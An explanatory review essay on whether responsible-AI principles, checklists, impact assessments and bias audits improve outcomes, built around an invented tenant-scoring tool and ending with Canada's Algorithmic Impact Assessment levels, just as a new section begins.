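# Do responsible AI checklists and ethical principles change outcomes?

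## Principles, checklists, impact assessments and bias audits

"Responsible AI" is the usual name for efforts to make artificial intelligence systems fair to the people they judge and to make sure that somebody is accountable for the results. Most of the systems at issue do administrative work, such as sorting job applications, setting credit limits, picking out benefit claims for investigation or scoring prospective tenants. Organisations take two approaches. Principle-based ethics means judging a system by reasoning from stated values such as justice, autonomy and the avoidance of harm. Process-based practice means requiring set steps while people build and use the system, such as checklists, assessments, documentation, audits and sign-offs. The two overlap, because people who write checklists choose the items with some value in mind, but they differ in whether a company relies mainly on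 its staff's judgement or on routine. Some critics think neither approach addresses the source of the injustice, which they trace to earlier matters, for instance who controls the system and what they want it for.

According to *Putting AI ethics to work*, a review of tools for applying ethics in practice, governments, companies and civil society groups published most of the high-level statements of principles between 2016 and 2019. Computer scientists then treated fairness as an engineering problem and developed metrics and software toolkits for finding and reducing bias. Around 2020, attention moved to how to apply the principles, and proposals for impact assessments, audits and standards multiplied. Of the 169 AI ethics documents from 2016 to 2020 in the review, only 39 offered a tool that a practitioner could use on an actual system. Legal duties followed. New York City, for example,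 has required employers since July 2023 to obtain bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, examines this requirement in detail.

### A tool that ranks tenants

Suppose a letting company manages several thousand flats and receives about forty applications for each vacancy. It buys a tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 using their credit file, eviction history and criminal record. The score is meant to reflect how likely the applicant is to pay the rent on time for a year. Staff offer viewings to the highest scorers first, and anyone who scores below 60 is automatically refused.

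The company is invented, but its tool resembles real ones. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), an American advocacy coalition, describes landlords using AI systems that draw on the same three kinds of record. TechEquity (2024), another advocacy group, surveyed 400 California landlords and found that almost two-thirds had received screening reports containing an AI-generated score or recommendation.

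Someone reasoning from principles would begin with what the tool does to a person. Justice concerns whether it is fair to refuse a flat to a woman whose last landlord took her to court and lost. Autonomy concerns whether she can find out why she scored 43 and get a mistake corrected. Avoiding harm means asking where she will live if every landlord in town buys the same score. These questions could lead the company to drop the tool, which most procedures will never recommend. But they don't give an engineer a specific task, and two conscientious managers could answer them differently if one thinks a landlord owes applicants an accurate prediction and the other thinks a landlord owes each of them a hearing.

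A checklist is a fixed list of questions or tasks to complete at set points in a project. An item for this tool might read: "Confirm that the eviction data exclude cases that the tenant won or the court dismissed. Sign and date." An engineer can do that in an afternoon, and a manager can check whether she has done it. But the item only helps if its author already knew that dismissed cases were a problem. A checklist borrowed from a medical imaging project would not mention them.

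An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured written account, usually made before deployment, of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. In its assessment, the letting company would list the people at risk: applicants who pay part of their rent with a government housing voucher, recent immigrants with no credit file, and people who share a name with someone who has a criminal record. It would estimate how likely and how serious the harm is for each group, propose a remedy (such as having a member of staff read every application with a thin credit history), and record who approved the launch.

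*Putting AI ethics to work* traces impact assessments to American environmental legislation of 1969–70, from which they spread to privacy in the 1990s and then into European data protection law. Environmental assessment carries a legal duty to involve the public, though nobody has defined involvement very clearly. An AI assessment built on that model would oblige the letting company to hear from tenants, whereas one built as an internal form would let the company and the vendor settle everything between them.

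A bias audit measures how a system's results differ between groups, such as racial groups or sexes. The auditor would count how many of last year's applicants in each group cleared the 60-point line, but would not consider whether applicants should be judged on eviction records. In finance and engineering, an audit is broader. An independent examiner checks evidence of what an organisation did against a standard, which requires records. If the letting company kept no log of which version of the score it used in March, no examiner could audit its use of the score that month.

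*Putting AI ethics to work* found that people in the field use "audit" and "impact assessment" interchangeably. It sensibly distinguishes them by timing, so that an impact assessment predicts effects beforehand and an audit examines what is already happening. Checklists are used in both.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and false positives

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool puts 50 of the men and 40 of the women above the cutoff. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects or recommends, so it is 50% for men and 40% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. It is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men, who have the highest rate.

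The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group more than another. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had selected 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78, which the rule treats as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from employment law and has no special standing in housing, but the same ratio can be calculated there.

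The four-fifths rule was never meant as a strict cutoff, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's wording in the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024) allows for exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may mean little when the numbers are small. If the tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but the gap is only two people. A ratio above 0.8 may still amount to adverse impact when the difference is statistically and practically significant. If the tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. In the original example, 50 against 40, a gap at least that wide would turn up about 15% of the time even if the tool treated men and women identically.

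The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. If the tool accepts 95% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is about 0.95, comfortably above the threshold, yet the tool refuses women twice as often as men (10% against 5%). Refusals are what matter to someone looking for a home. A tool that ranks people has no selection rate until someone chooses a cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues describe one convention, which counts the share of each group scoring above the median. But if the letting company shows a flat only to the top five of forty applicants, the make-up of the top twenty is a poor guide to who gets a viewing.

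None of these measures takes account of whether the tool was right about anyone. The false positive rate does. Among people who do not have the predicted trait, it is the share whom the system wrongly flags. Here the trait is falling behind on the rent and the flag is a score below 60, so a false positive is an applicant who would have paid reliably and got a refusal. Imagine knowing the truth about all 200 applicants:

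| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would pay reliably | 80 | 80 |
| Selected | 50 | 40 |
| Refused, but would have paid | 32 | 44 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 32 ÷ 80 = 40% | 44 ÷ 80 = 55% |

Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal error rates. If the company adjusts the tool until it selects 45 men and 45 women, the impact ratio becomes 1. But if the refused men include 36 reliable payers and the refused women include 44, the false positive rates are 45% for men and 55% for women. An audit confined to selection rates would not show this difference.

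A real company couldn't fill in the fourth row of that table from its own files, because it learns whether applicants pay only by letting flats to them. To estimate the rate, it would have to accept some low scorers at random and see whether they paid, or find out how refused applicants paid their rent elsewhere. Calculating a selection rate takes only a count, which partly explains why the measure is popular.

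### Following a procedure and reaching a just result

The four-fifths rule measures results regardless of intent, which has put it in legal trouble in the United States. The idea behind it goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had little to do with job performance and disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that the law prohibited practices that were "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

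The US Justice Department now reads the law much more narrowly. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the employment guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional, because they provide for liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. The department's main concern is what employers do to avoid liability. For example, the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, because it feared a lawsuit over the disparity. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that throwing them out was itself discrimination. Whether or not the constitutional argument is right, an organisation that manages its outcomes by group can end up wronging individuals.

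The EEOC plans to issue a final rescission of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. The statute that allows claims over unequal effects remains in force (National Law Review, *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda*, 2026), and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it. Auditors can still calculate impact ratios if the guidelines are rescinded.

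Responsible AI has the same gap between form and operation. The letting company could apply the same 60-point line to every applicant, with a checklist signed by the engineer, an assessment on file and an audit showing an impact ratio of 0.85 for women. Its tool could still refuse nearly every applicant with a housing voucher because of old credit-card debts, even though the voucher would cover most of the rent. An audit by sex and race would not show this because it does not report results for voucher holders. Substantive justice concerns whether a system's purpose, results and distribution of burdens are just, rather than whether anyone followed a procedure, and the company's paperwork is little evidence of that.

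Procedures are still useful because an outsider can check whether the company followed them, whereas she cannot check its good intentions. But a company can adopt the visible forms a rule asks for without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change, which is called symbolic compliance. The letting company would be doing this if it wrote its impact assessment a week after launch, rated every risk "medium" and changed nothing. Even then, the people who filled in the form may sincerely believe that they have dealt with the risks.

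### Four things "it works" can mean

The effectiveness of a checklist, assessment or audit is whether using it causes the intended change. That is a separate matter from whether people find it clear and convenient, and "it works" can refer to at least four different changes. They form a ladder, and the checklist item about dismissed eviction cases shows the rungs:

1. People notice a problem. The engineer looks at the data and finds that the tool counts dismissed cases as evictions.
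2. They decide differently. Her manager postpones the launch and tells the vendor to take those cases out.
3. The deployed system changes. The version that staff are using in June no longer counts them.
4. Affected people fare better. Applicants with a dismissed case in their past get flats that they would otherwise have lost.

A tool can succeed at one stage and have no effect at the next. The manager may read the engineer's note and launch on schedule anyway, or the vendor may refuse to alter its model for one customer because it sells the same model to all of them. Each stage also requires its own kind of evidence. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a checklist helps engineers spot problems, by giving it to half of them and a blank sheet to the rest. Learning what they decide requires access to real projects, or at least a realistic imitation of one. Showing that a system changed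 requires comparing versions of it, and showing that people fared better requires following the applicants and credibly estimating what would have happened to them otherwise. At every stage, the evidence must also show that the tool caused the change, which it didn't if, for example, the vendor dropped dismissed cases because a court ordered it to.

A lawsuit over tenant scoring shows why changing a deployed system may not change outcomes for the people it affects. SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants, was accused of discrimination and argued that it should not be liable because landlords make the final decision. The judge let the claims over its scoring go ahead. Under the settlement that followed, SafeRent may not include its score in screening reports in certain cases, including when the applicant uses a housing voucher (Fortune, 2024). This change came from a lawsuit rather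 than a checklist, and it may not have led to more voucher holders signing leases. Most landlords receive the underlying background reports along with the score, according to research cited by TechEquity, so they can still reject applicants based on those reports.

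## The case for starting from ethical principles

Most of the procedures described so far assume that the letting company will use its scoring tool. A bias audit counts who clears the 60-point line, and the checklist item about dismissed eviction cases makes the score more accurate, but neither gives anyone a reason to ask whether a score should decide who gets a home. People who favour starting from principles want to settle that question first. They also think checklists depend on values, since an engineer can't explain why dismissed cases matter without appealing to what is fair to the tenant.

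### Five principles, four of them from medicine

By 2019 so many organisations had published principles that Floridi and Cowls (2019) feared a "market for principles" in which companies would choose whichever set suited them. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, they compared six prominent sets, including one from a House of Lords committee and one from an EU advisory group, and grouped all 47 principles under five headings: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability.

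The first four come from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Philosophers call this approach principlism. The fifth, explicability, was added for AI and covers both how a system works and who is responsible for that. Floridi and Cowls think the other four depend on it. Nobody can tell whether a tenant score does harm without knowing what it does, and an applicant can't demand justice from a company if she doesn't know who is responsible for her score of 43.

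Medicine is also the best evidence that principles can change conduct. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, recounts how the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, told doctors to do what was best for patients but took a paternalistic view of what that meant. Respect for the patient's own wishes came much later, partly in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. The Belmont Report of 1978 then tied each of its principles to a procedure. Respect for persons led to informed consent, beneficence to an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to rules on choosing research subjects. Consent forms exist because people first decided that a patient's wishes counted, even though a hospital can treat the forms as a formality. The chapter *Principled effects* traces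 the indirect influence of Beauchamp and Childress's book throughout health law and ethics. But legislation and ethics committees backed medicine's principles, so its record is weak evidence for what principles do by themselves.

### Specifying and balancing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, the four medical principles have no fixed ranking and are binding prima facie, meaning that each holds unless another outweighs it in the case at hand. This resembles the moral theory of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should go unless a neighbour needs driving to hospital.

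Applying the principles requires specification and balancing. Specifying a principle means narrowing it, by adding who, what and when, until somebody can act on it. A letting company can't act on "treat applicants justly" alone. A narrower version would be "do not refuse anyone because of records that are poor evidence of whether they will pay this rent", which could be narrowed further to "ignore eviction cases that the tenant won, and ignore old credit-card debts if a housing voucher covers most of the rent". An engineer can carry out that last instruction, but each step towards it needs an argument. For instance, the company might object that a tenant with a voucher still owes part of the rent every month, so old debts are relevant.

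Making principles more specific can also remove a conflict between them, such as one between fairness and privacy, so that nobody has to decide which matters more. To predict fairly for applicants with little or no credit history, the company needs to know more about them. Their bank statements would show whether they have paid rent on time, but also where they shop and which doctors they see. The company could instead request records of rent payments only, from these applicants only, and with their permission.

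Other conflicts remain however far the principles are narrowed, and somebody has to judge which consideration matters more, which is called balancing. In the invented figures for 200 applicants, the tool refused 110 people, of whom 34 would have fallen behind on the rent and 76 would have paid reliably. The company therefore turns away more than two good tenants for each bad one it avoids. With forty applicants per flat, it has to refuse nearly everyone anyway, so the number of refusals is not an objection in itself, but it matters who bears them. A landlord who picks a bad tenant loses some months' rent and the cost of an eviction, while a reliable payer with a low score may end up with nowhere to live.

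The same method can test whether the tool should be used at all. Floridi and Cowls describe autonomy in AI as a "decide-to-delegate" model. People should keep the power to choose which decisions they hand over, give one up only for an overriding reason such as efficacy, and be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. The letting company delegates because its staff can't read forty applications for every vacancy. Staff could instead check that each applicant's income or voucher covers the rent and then draw lots. An audit of the score would not compare it with such a lottery. But if the lottery led to only slightly more arrears, efficacy would be a weak reason to use the score, and the harm to reliable payers with bad records would be a strong reason to drop it.

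However, the landlord decides whether to delegate, and the applicant lives with the result. Floridi and Cowls recognise that a small fraction of humanity is building technology that transforms everyone else's lives. But a manager who starts from the benefits to landlords, and specifies everything else around them, may never think of the lottery.

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether balancing is a form of reasoning. Critics complain that Beauchamp and Childress often announce the result of balancing without giving reasons, and some would replace balancing with more specification. Defenders of balancing think it shows most clearly how people reach moral decisions. *Principlism's Balancing Act* makes the deeper objection that balancing and specification both require a theory of the good, an account of what makes a human life go well or badly, and that principlism lacks one.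 The housing example suggests this is right, because nobody can weigh 76 wrongly refused applicants against 34 bad debts without some view of how much a secure home matters.

In *Principlism, uncodifiability, and the problem of specification*, Furlan examines a further difficulty, the thesis that nobody can write out fully in advance what a principle requires. If the thesis is true, it is at least as serious a problem for a fixed list of questions, because someone who has only the list has nothing to reason from when a new kind of case comes up.

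### Agreement on words, disagreement on meaning

Floridi and Cowls worked from six documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84, including 19 by private companies and 18 by government agencies. They coded each document for the values in it and found eleven values in total.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 |
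| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in every document, and two of Floridi and Cowls's five, beneficence and autonomy, appeared in fewer than half, so the agreement looks weaker in the larger sample. The headings are also broad. "Justice and fairness" covered consistency, the absence of bias, diversity, a right to redress and access to the benefits of AI. The 68 documents counted under it would include both a company's commitment to remove bias from its data and a union's call for profits to be shared.

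Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, which issues and people they applied to, and how to put them into practice. Transparency could mean publishing source code, explaining how a system uses data, or admitting the system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Depending on the document, responsibility fell on developers, designers, institutions or whole industries. Some recommendations also conflict. Larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

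The letting company could sign a statement on transparency and take it to mean telling applicants that it uses a score, while a tenants' union could sign the same statement and expect the company to disclose every record behind a refusal. Floridi and Cowls warn that similar terms often carry different meanings, and that their six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. The larger collection had the same slant, with 34 of its 84 documents coming from the United States and Britain and no African or South American country represented in its own right. According to *Responsible AI* (2026), governments, industry bodies and academic institutions have now proposed more than 160 sets of principles.

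### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Mittelstadt accepts that principles have worked in medicine, with some failures, but argues that AI development lacks the conditions that made this possible. Doctors, for example, share an aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. A private AI company owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders. In the housing example, the vendor's customer is the landlord, so nobody involved is obliged to take the applicant's side when her interests conflict with the landlord's.

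Like AI developers, hospitals have budgets, and private firms develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt thinks this resemblance is superficial, because hospitals and treatment developers work under strict rules that protect patients, whereas the rules protecting people from AI systems are patchy. He adds that starting from principles could be called a success if the AI ethics movement produced regulation with comparable duties to the people affected.

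Doctors also inherit centuries of argument about what a good doctor does, and a record of past failures and the standards that followed them. Mittelstadt finds the professional codes in computing short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines and build systems for almost every field. He attributes the vagueness of AI principles to this diversity, since only very abstract statements can cover so many uses. Developers also often never see the people their decisions affect, and responsibility for a mistake may be spread over a large team.

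The abstraction hides real disputes. Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, meaning that reasonable people disagree about them because of their wider political and moral beliefs. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents to help turn such concepts into working rules. AI development has no method with a comparable record in commercial use. Mittelstadt points out that agreement on a principle does not extend to the rules people derive from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own defence. Everyone at the letting company may agree that selection should be fair, but they would still have to justify a cut-off of 60.

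Last, doctors who break the rules can lose their licences, and injured patients can sue. Software engineers in most countries need no licence, so they can keep working even if a professional body expels them. Mittelstadt cites an experiment in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' decisions. He also cites a meta-analysis across many occupations that found codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture.

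Mittelstadt wants licences for developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and case studies from which the field can build up precedents. He also wants attention to move from individual developers' conduct to the organisations and business models that constrain them. All of this is compatible with keeping principles, which is why the word "alone" in his title matters. He regards continuing disagreement about principles as a sign that people are taking ethics seriously.

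### "Meaningless, isolated and toothless"

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes much further. He calls the principles meaningless because companies can define them to fit what they already do. He gives the example of the oil and gas industry, which promotes its use of AI under the heading of sustainability. He calls them isolated because universities teach engineers little ethics and the tech industry has a poor record on sexism and racism, so a code for a single product doesn't change the surrounding culture. And he calls them toothless because breaking them has no consequences. The outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects against its principles had no power to veto anything.

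Munn cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed that ethics was important but nobody said they took it into account in their development work. That fits his argument, but five companies is a small sample, and the answers don't show the cause. Developers may ignore principles because the principles are vague, because managers give developers no time, or because nobody checks.

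His boldest claim is that the principles do harm by taking money and expertise away from better projects. He doesn't estimate how much they take, or show that a company which stopped writing principles would spend the savings on audits. He prefers a broader politics of "AI justice", concerned with systems of oppression, and narrower technical work such as documenting datasets, testing accuracy and auditing. Both depend on values. For instance, an auditor has to decide whether to count acceptances or refusals, and that decision depends on what the auditor thinks applicants are owed.

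Defenders of guidelines have answered Munn on most of these points. People who define privacy differently can still agree on many particular violations of it, and a guideline can adopt the strictest definition or build on existing law. It can also require developers to choose and publish a definition. One set of guidelines contains more than 70 requirements, including a duty to decide how to weigh accuracy against explainability. It advises that accuracy may matter more in healthcare, explainability in policing, and both equally in recruitment. On this view, a broad word like "fairness" is useful because the right measure may differ from one setting to the next. If arrears are more common in one group than another and prediction is imperfect, no tool can satisfy every sensible measure of fairness at once.

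This answers the charge of meaninglessness well, at least for the more detailed guidelines. The answer to the charge of isolation is weaker. The same guidelines require companies to build a culture that strongly promotes ethical behaviour, which companies with a bad culture are the least likely to do. On toothlessness, defenders say that enforcement is a job for other institutions, and point to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that their own products meet European standards. But EU law backs the CE mark, so the example shows that self-certification can work when a false declaration has consequences, and Munn would presumably agree with that.

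### Doubts about the gap

Both Munn and his critics describe a gap between principles and practice that needs closing. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, argue that this picture is misleading, because it implies that the two are separate, that one leads in a straight line to the other, and that the relationship between them is fixed. In fieldwork with three startups that were revising both their principles and their practices, they found the two mixed together and changing each other. If that is typical, a company that writes its values first and then looks for a toolkit to implement them has misunderstood the task. But three startups that were already working on their values can't show that it is typical, and a large vendor that publishes a statement of principles and never looks at it again still has a gap between its principles and its practice.

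In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) chose a setting where indifference and greed are less plausible explanations for that gap. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people from police, companies, research and survivor support groups who were involved with AI systems against human trafficking. The interviewees shared a strong purpose but disagreed about what it required. Someone who sees trafficking mainly as a crime wants evidence for a prosecution, while someone who sees it as a harm wants to protect the victim, and each notices different problems in the same system.

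Some of the ethical choices looked like technical ones. Developers use certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but those features also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing them exposes some people to surveillance in the hope of finding others who need help. In the tenant score, counting a court filing as an "eviction" was also a decision about justice, though someone probably made it while cleaning data. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that organisations need established ways for designers to learn what affected people know, because designers won't discover what they have missed through a commitment to good values alone.

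The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* suggests, more radically, starting from the problem at hand and then deciding which principles apply. Values narrow whenever people put them into practice, and the paper proposes testing whether the narrowing can be reversed when outsiders complain. Starting from the problem may well be better for the letting company than starting from a list of five principles, because it would consider the woman with the dismissed court case before considering justice in the abstract. But it would still need the idea of justice to explain why refusing her was wrong.

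### What enforcement would fix

Suppose a law made the letting company honour its published principles, with inspectors and heavy fines. That would answer Munn's complaint that principles are toothless and Mittelstadt's that they lack sanctions. A law could also give the company duties to applicants, which would provide much of what Mittelstadt finds missing from the relationship between developers and the public. These objections therefore apply to principles without enforcement. O'Hara (2026) points out in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that the law makes no general demand that anyone be ethical.

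Better principles would not fix a lack of support inside companies either. An engineer who needs two weeks to check the eviction data would still not get them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI but often still lacked the training and organisational backing to act on it.

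The new law would not resolve the objection that the principles' meaning is contested, and fines might make the problem worse. A company that risks a penalty has good reason to defend the narrowest reading of "fair", for example that everyone faces the same 60-point line. An authority would have to rule on whether that is enough and record its decision so that the next company knew what was required. Medicine has bodies that do this. AI development needs them as much as it needs punishments. A company that replaced its principles with an audit would need them too, because somebody must still choose what the audit measures.

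The remaining objection, about balancing, does apply to principles themselves. Two inspectors could apply the method carefully and still disagree about how to weigh a reliable payer's lost home against a landlord's unpaid rent. One might pass the tool and the other fail it, and the five principles would not settle which was right.

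## The case for checklists and required assessments

A procedure can make sure that people have the two inspectors' argument before the letting company starts refusing applicants, that a named person settles it, and that an outsider can look up the decision later. It does not determine which inspector is right. Supporters of process-based practice think most failures happen in routine steps like these. The engineer who prepared the eviction data probably had no objection to treating applicants justly, but nobody asked her about dismissed cases, and she had a deadline on Friday.

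### Getting fairness onto the schedule

People who build AI systems describe their work in much the same way. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, mostly product managers, data scientists, engineers and designers. They interviewed some of the practitioners about how their teams handled fairness, then took a draft checklist to workshops with 38 people and revised it after each of two rounds.

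Many participants cared about fairness, but their teams had no set way of working on it. An engineer might notice a problem by chance and mention it to whoever sat nearby. One participant said that without a checkpoint where someone was supposed to speak up, the only way to raise a concern was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel". Others worried that doing so would hurt their careers. Another said that when a team has more work than time, it first drops whatever isn't part of an official process.

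A checklist makes it easier to speak up. An engineer doesn't have to accuse her colleagues of carelessness if the launch can't go ahead until every item is filled in. Some participants in a study by Madaio and colleagues had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. Once their company had a list of accessibility checks, one person asking for a review was enough to make teams hold back products they would previously have released. The researchers note a similar effect in surgery, where checklists made nurses more willing to raise safety concerns.

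The engineer doesn't need expertise in ethics either. One participant said that people want to do the right thing but don't know what to ask. A good list supplies the questions, and it can do so at a useful moment. Many earlier checklists were organized by principle, but teams don't organize their work that way. The new one followed six stages of a project, from the first idea to changes after launch, and Madaio and colleagues asked participants where their teams already paused, so that the questions could go there. For the vendor of the tenant score, one such pause might be the meeting where it approves the training data.

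In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2020) sorted just over a hundred published tools into a grid, with the five principles of Floridi and Cowls along one side and the stages of building a machine-learning system along the other. A developer could look up "justice" at the data-collection stage and see which tools were available. The tools were unevenly spread, with many for explaining a model's outputs during testing, and a lot of them were hard to use. A vendor relying on these tools would get plenty of help in explaining a score of 43 and much less in deciding whether to score tenants at all.

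### Lists that people tick without thinking

Aviation shows how a sensible checklist can fail. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. After a series of crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that the list was only the "outer shell" of the problem, and that an airline's routines and culture largely determined whether pilots used it properly.

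Fairness is harder to reduce to a checklist than pre-flight safety, because there are no agreed steps for making a tenant-screening score fair. Madaio and colleagues therefore model their checklist on those used in structural engineering to confirm that the right colleagues have met and discussed the risks. Its items ask a team to "scrutinize" its plans and define its own criteria for fairness, but set no thresholds. This makes the checklist harder to game but also harder to enforce, because a manager can confirm that a discussion took place without learning whether it was any good.

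The participants had their own doubts about checklists. One feared that highly procedural processes would lead people to treat fairness as a procedure. Another remembered security checklists that had convinced people their products were secure when they weren't. Several expected teams to complete items superficially. Yet participants also wanted companies to judge managers partly on fairness, because otherwise participants couldn't justify spending time on it. That wish conflicts with their worry about superficial compliance. If a vice-president sees a red, yellow or green fairness rating for every product each quarter, she may well free up some engineers' time to fix the red ones, but product managers will also have a reason to seek a green rating whether or not their products are fair.

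The study can't show how that would turn out, because participants gave their opinions of the checklist before any team had piloted it. They were recruited largely through mailing lists and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness. Even they thought it would be especially difficult to ask affected groups for their views and to monitor fairness after launch. In the housing example, those are the checklist items most likely to bring the woman with the dismissed court case to the team's attention.

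### Who signs, and what stays on file

A ticked item is a claim, and somebody has to check it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an internal audit for this purpose, which a company's own staff carry out before launch. It has five stages. At the vendor of the tenant score, the work might go like this:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the score is for, compare that purpose with the company's stated principles, and consider whom it could harm.
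2. Mapping: they find out who built each part and who will use it, interview some of those people, and start a list of ways the tool could fail.
3. Collecting documents: they gather a description of where the eviction records came from and a "model card", which is a short statement of what a model is for and how well it performs.
4. Testing: they try to make the tool fail, for example by entering applicants who share a name with someone who has a criminal record, and then rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
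5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, recommend what to fix or whether to launch, and file the whole record.

An internal audit uses principles at both the start and the end, so it depends on reasoning about principles rather than replacing it. Much of what the audit adds is evidence. If nobody at the vendor can produce a description of the eviction records, for example, the auditors have found a problem before they test anything. Internal auditors can also see source code and training data that a vendor would rarely show an outsider, and they can act while the tool is still easy to change. But the company they audit pays their salaries, a weakness that Raji and colleagues acknowledge. Their framework was a proposal illustrated with invented cases, so it shows what an audit could cover, not what audits achieve.

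Published frameworks now extend this sort of record-keeping to whole organisations. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation using it assigns responsibility, works out whom a system affects, measures the risks and decides what to do about them. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) summarises the framework alongside ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under that standard, an organisation must assess how its systems could affect individuals and societies, including people's legal position and life opportunities. It can then seek certification from an outside body. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying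 out and writing up an assessment.

An organisation following these documents is meant to look for harm and deal with it, but it largely decides for itself how much harm is acceptable. The resulting assessments aren't uniform either. Bogucka and colleagues report that 38 methods of impact assessment existed by 2021, with no consensus on what an assessment should contain.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

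Canada's federal government avoided that variety by writing one questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for all the departments it covers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since April 2019, requires a department to complete and publish the assessment before it starts using an automated decision system. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for the civil service. The Directive covers systems ranging from simple rules to neural networks if they make or support an administrative decision about a person, such as whether to grant a benefit. A senior official in the department is responsible for each system.

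Suppose a department that pays a rent subsidy wants to score applications with a tool like the letting company's. Its staff would answer 106 questions online. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 of them add points for risk and 41 add points for safeguards.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
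| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total risk | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| Total mitigation | 41 | 77 |

The project questions cover the reasons for automating the decision, a topic the government added in 2023. This partly answers the complaint that procedures take the use of a tool for granted. The impact questions cover rights, health and income, and whether the department could reverse a wrong decision. The other safeguards include data quality checks, privacy protection and a way for people to challenge a decision.

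If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from its risk score; otherwise the risk score doesn't change. The result, as a percentage, places the system in one of four levels: Level I (0–25%, little or no impact), Level II (26–50%, moderate), Level III (51–75%, high) or Level IV (76–100%, very high). In the Directive's 2023 text, the main duties vary by level as follows.

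| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
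| Explanation | General, published | Given with each refusal | Given with each refusal | Given with each refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the Directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency, better testing and monitoring, and stronger accountability for senior officials among the changes. Peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

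### How one point can remove the human decision-maker

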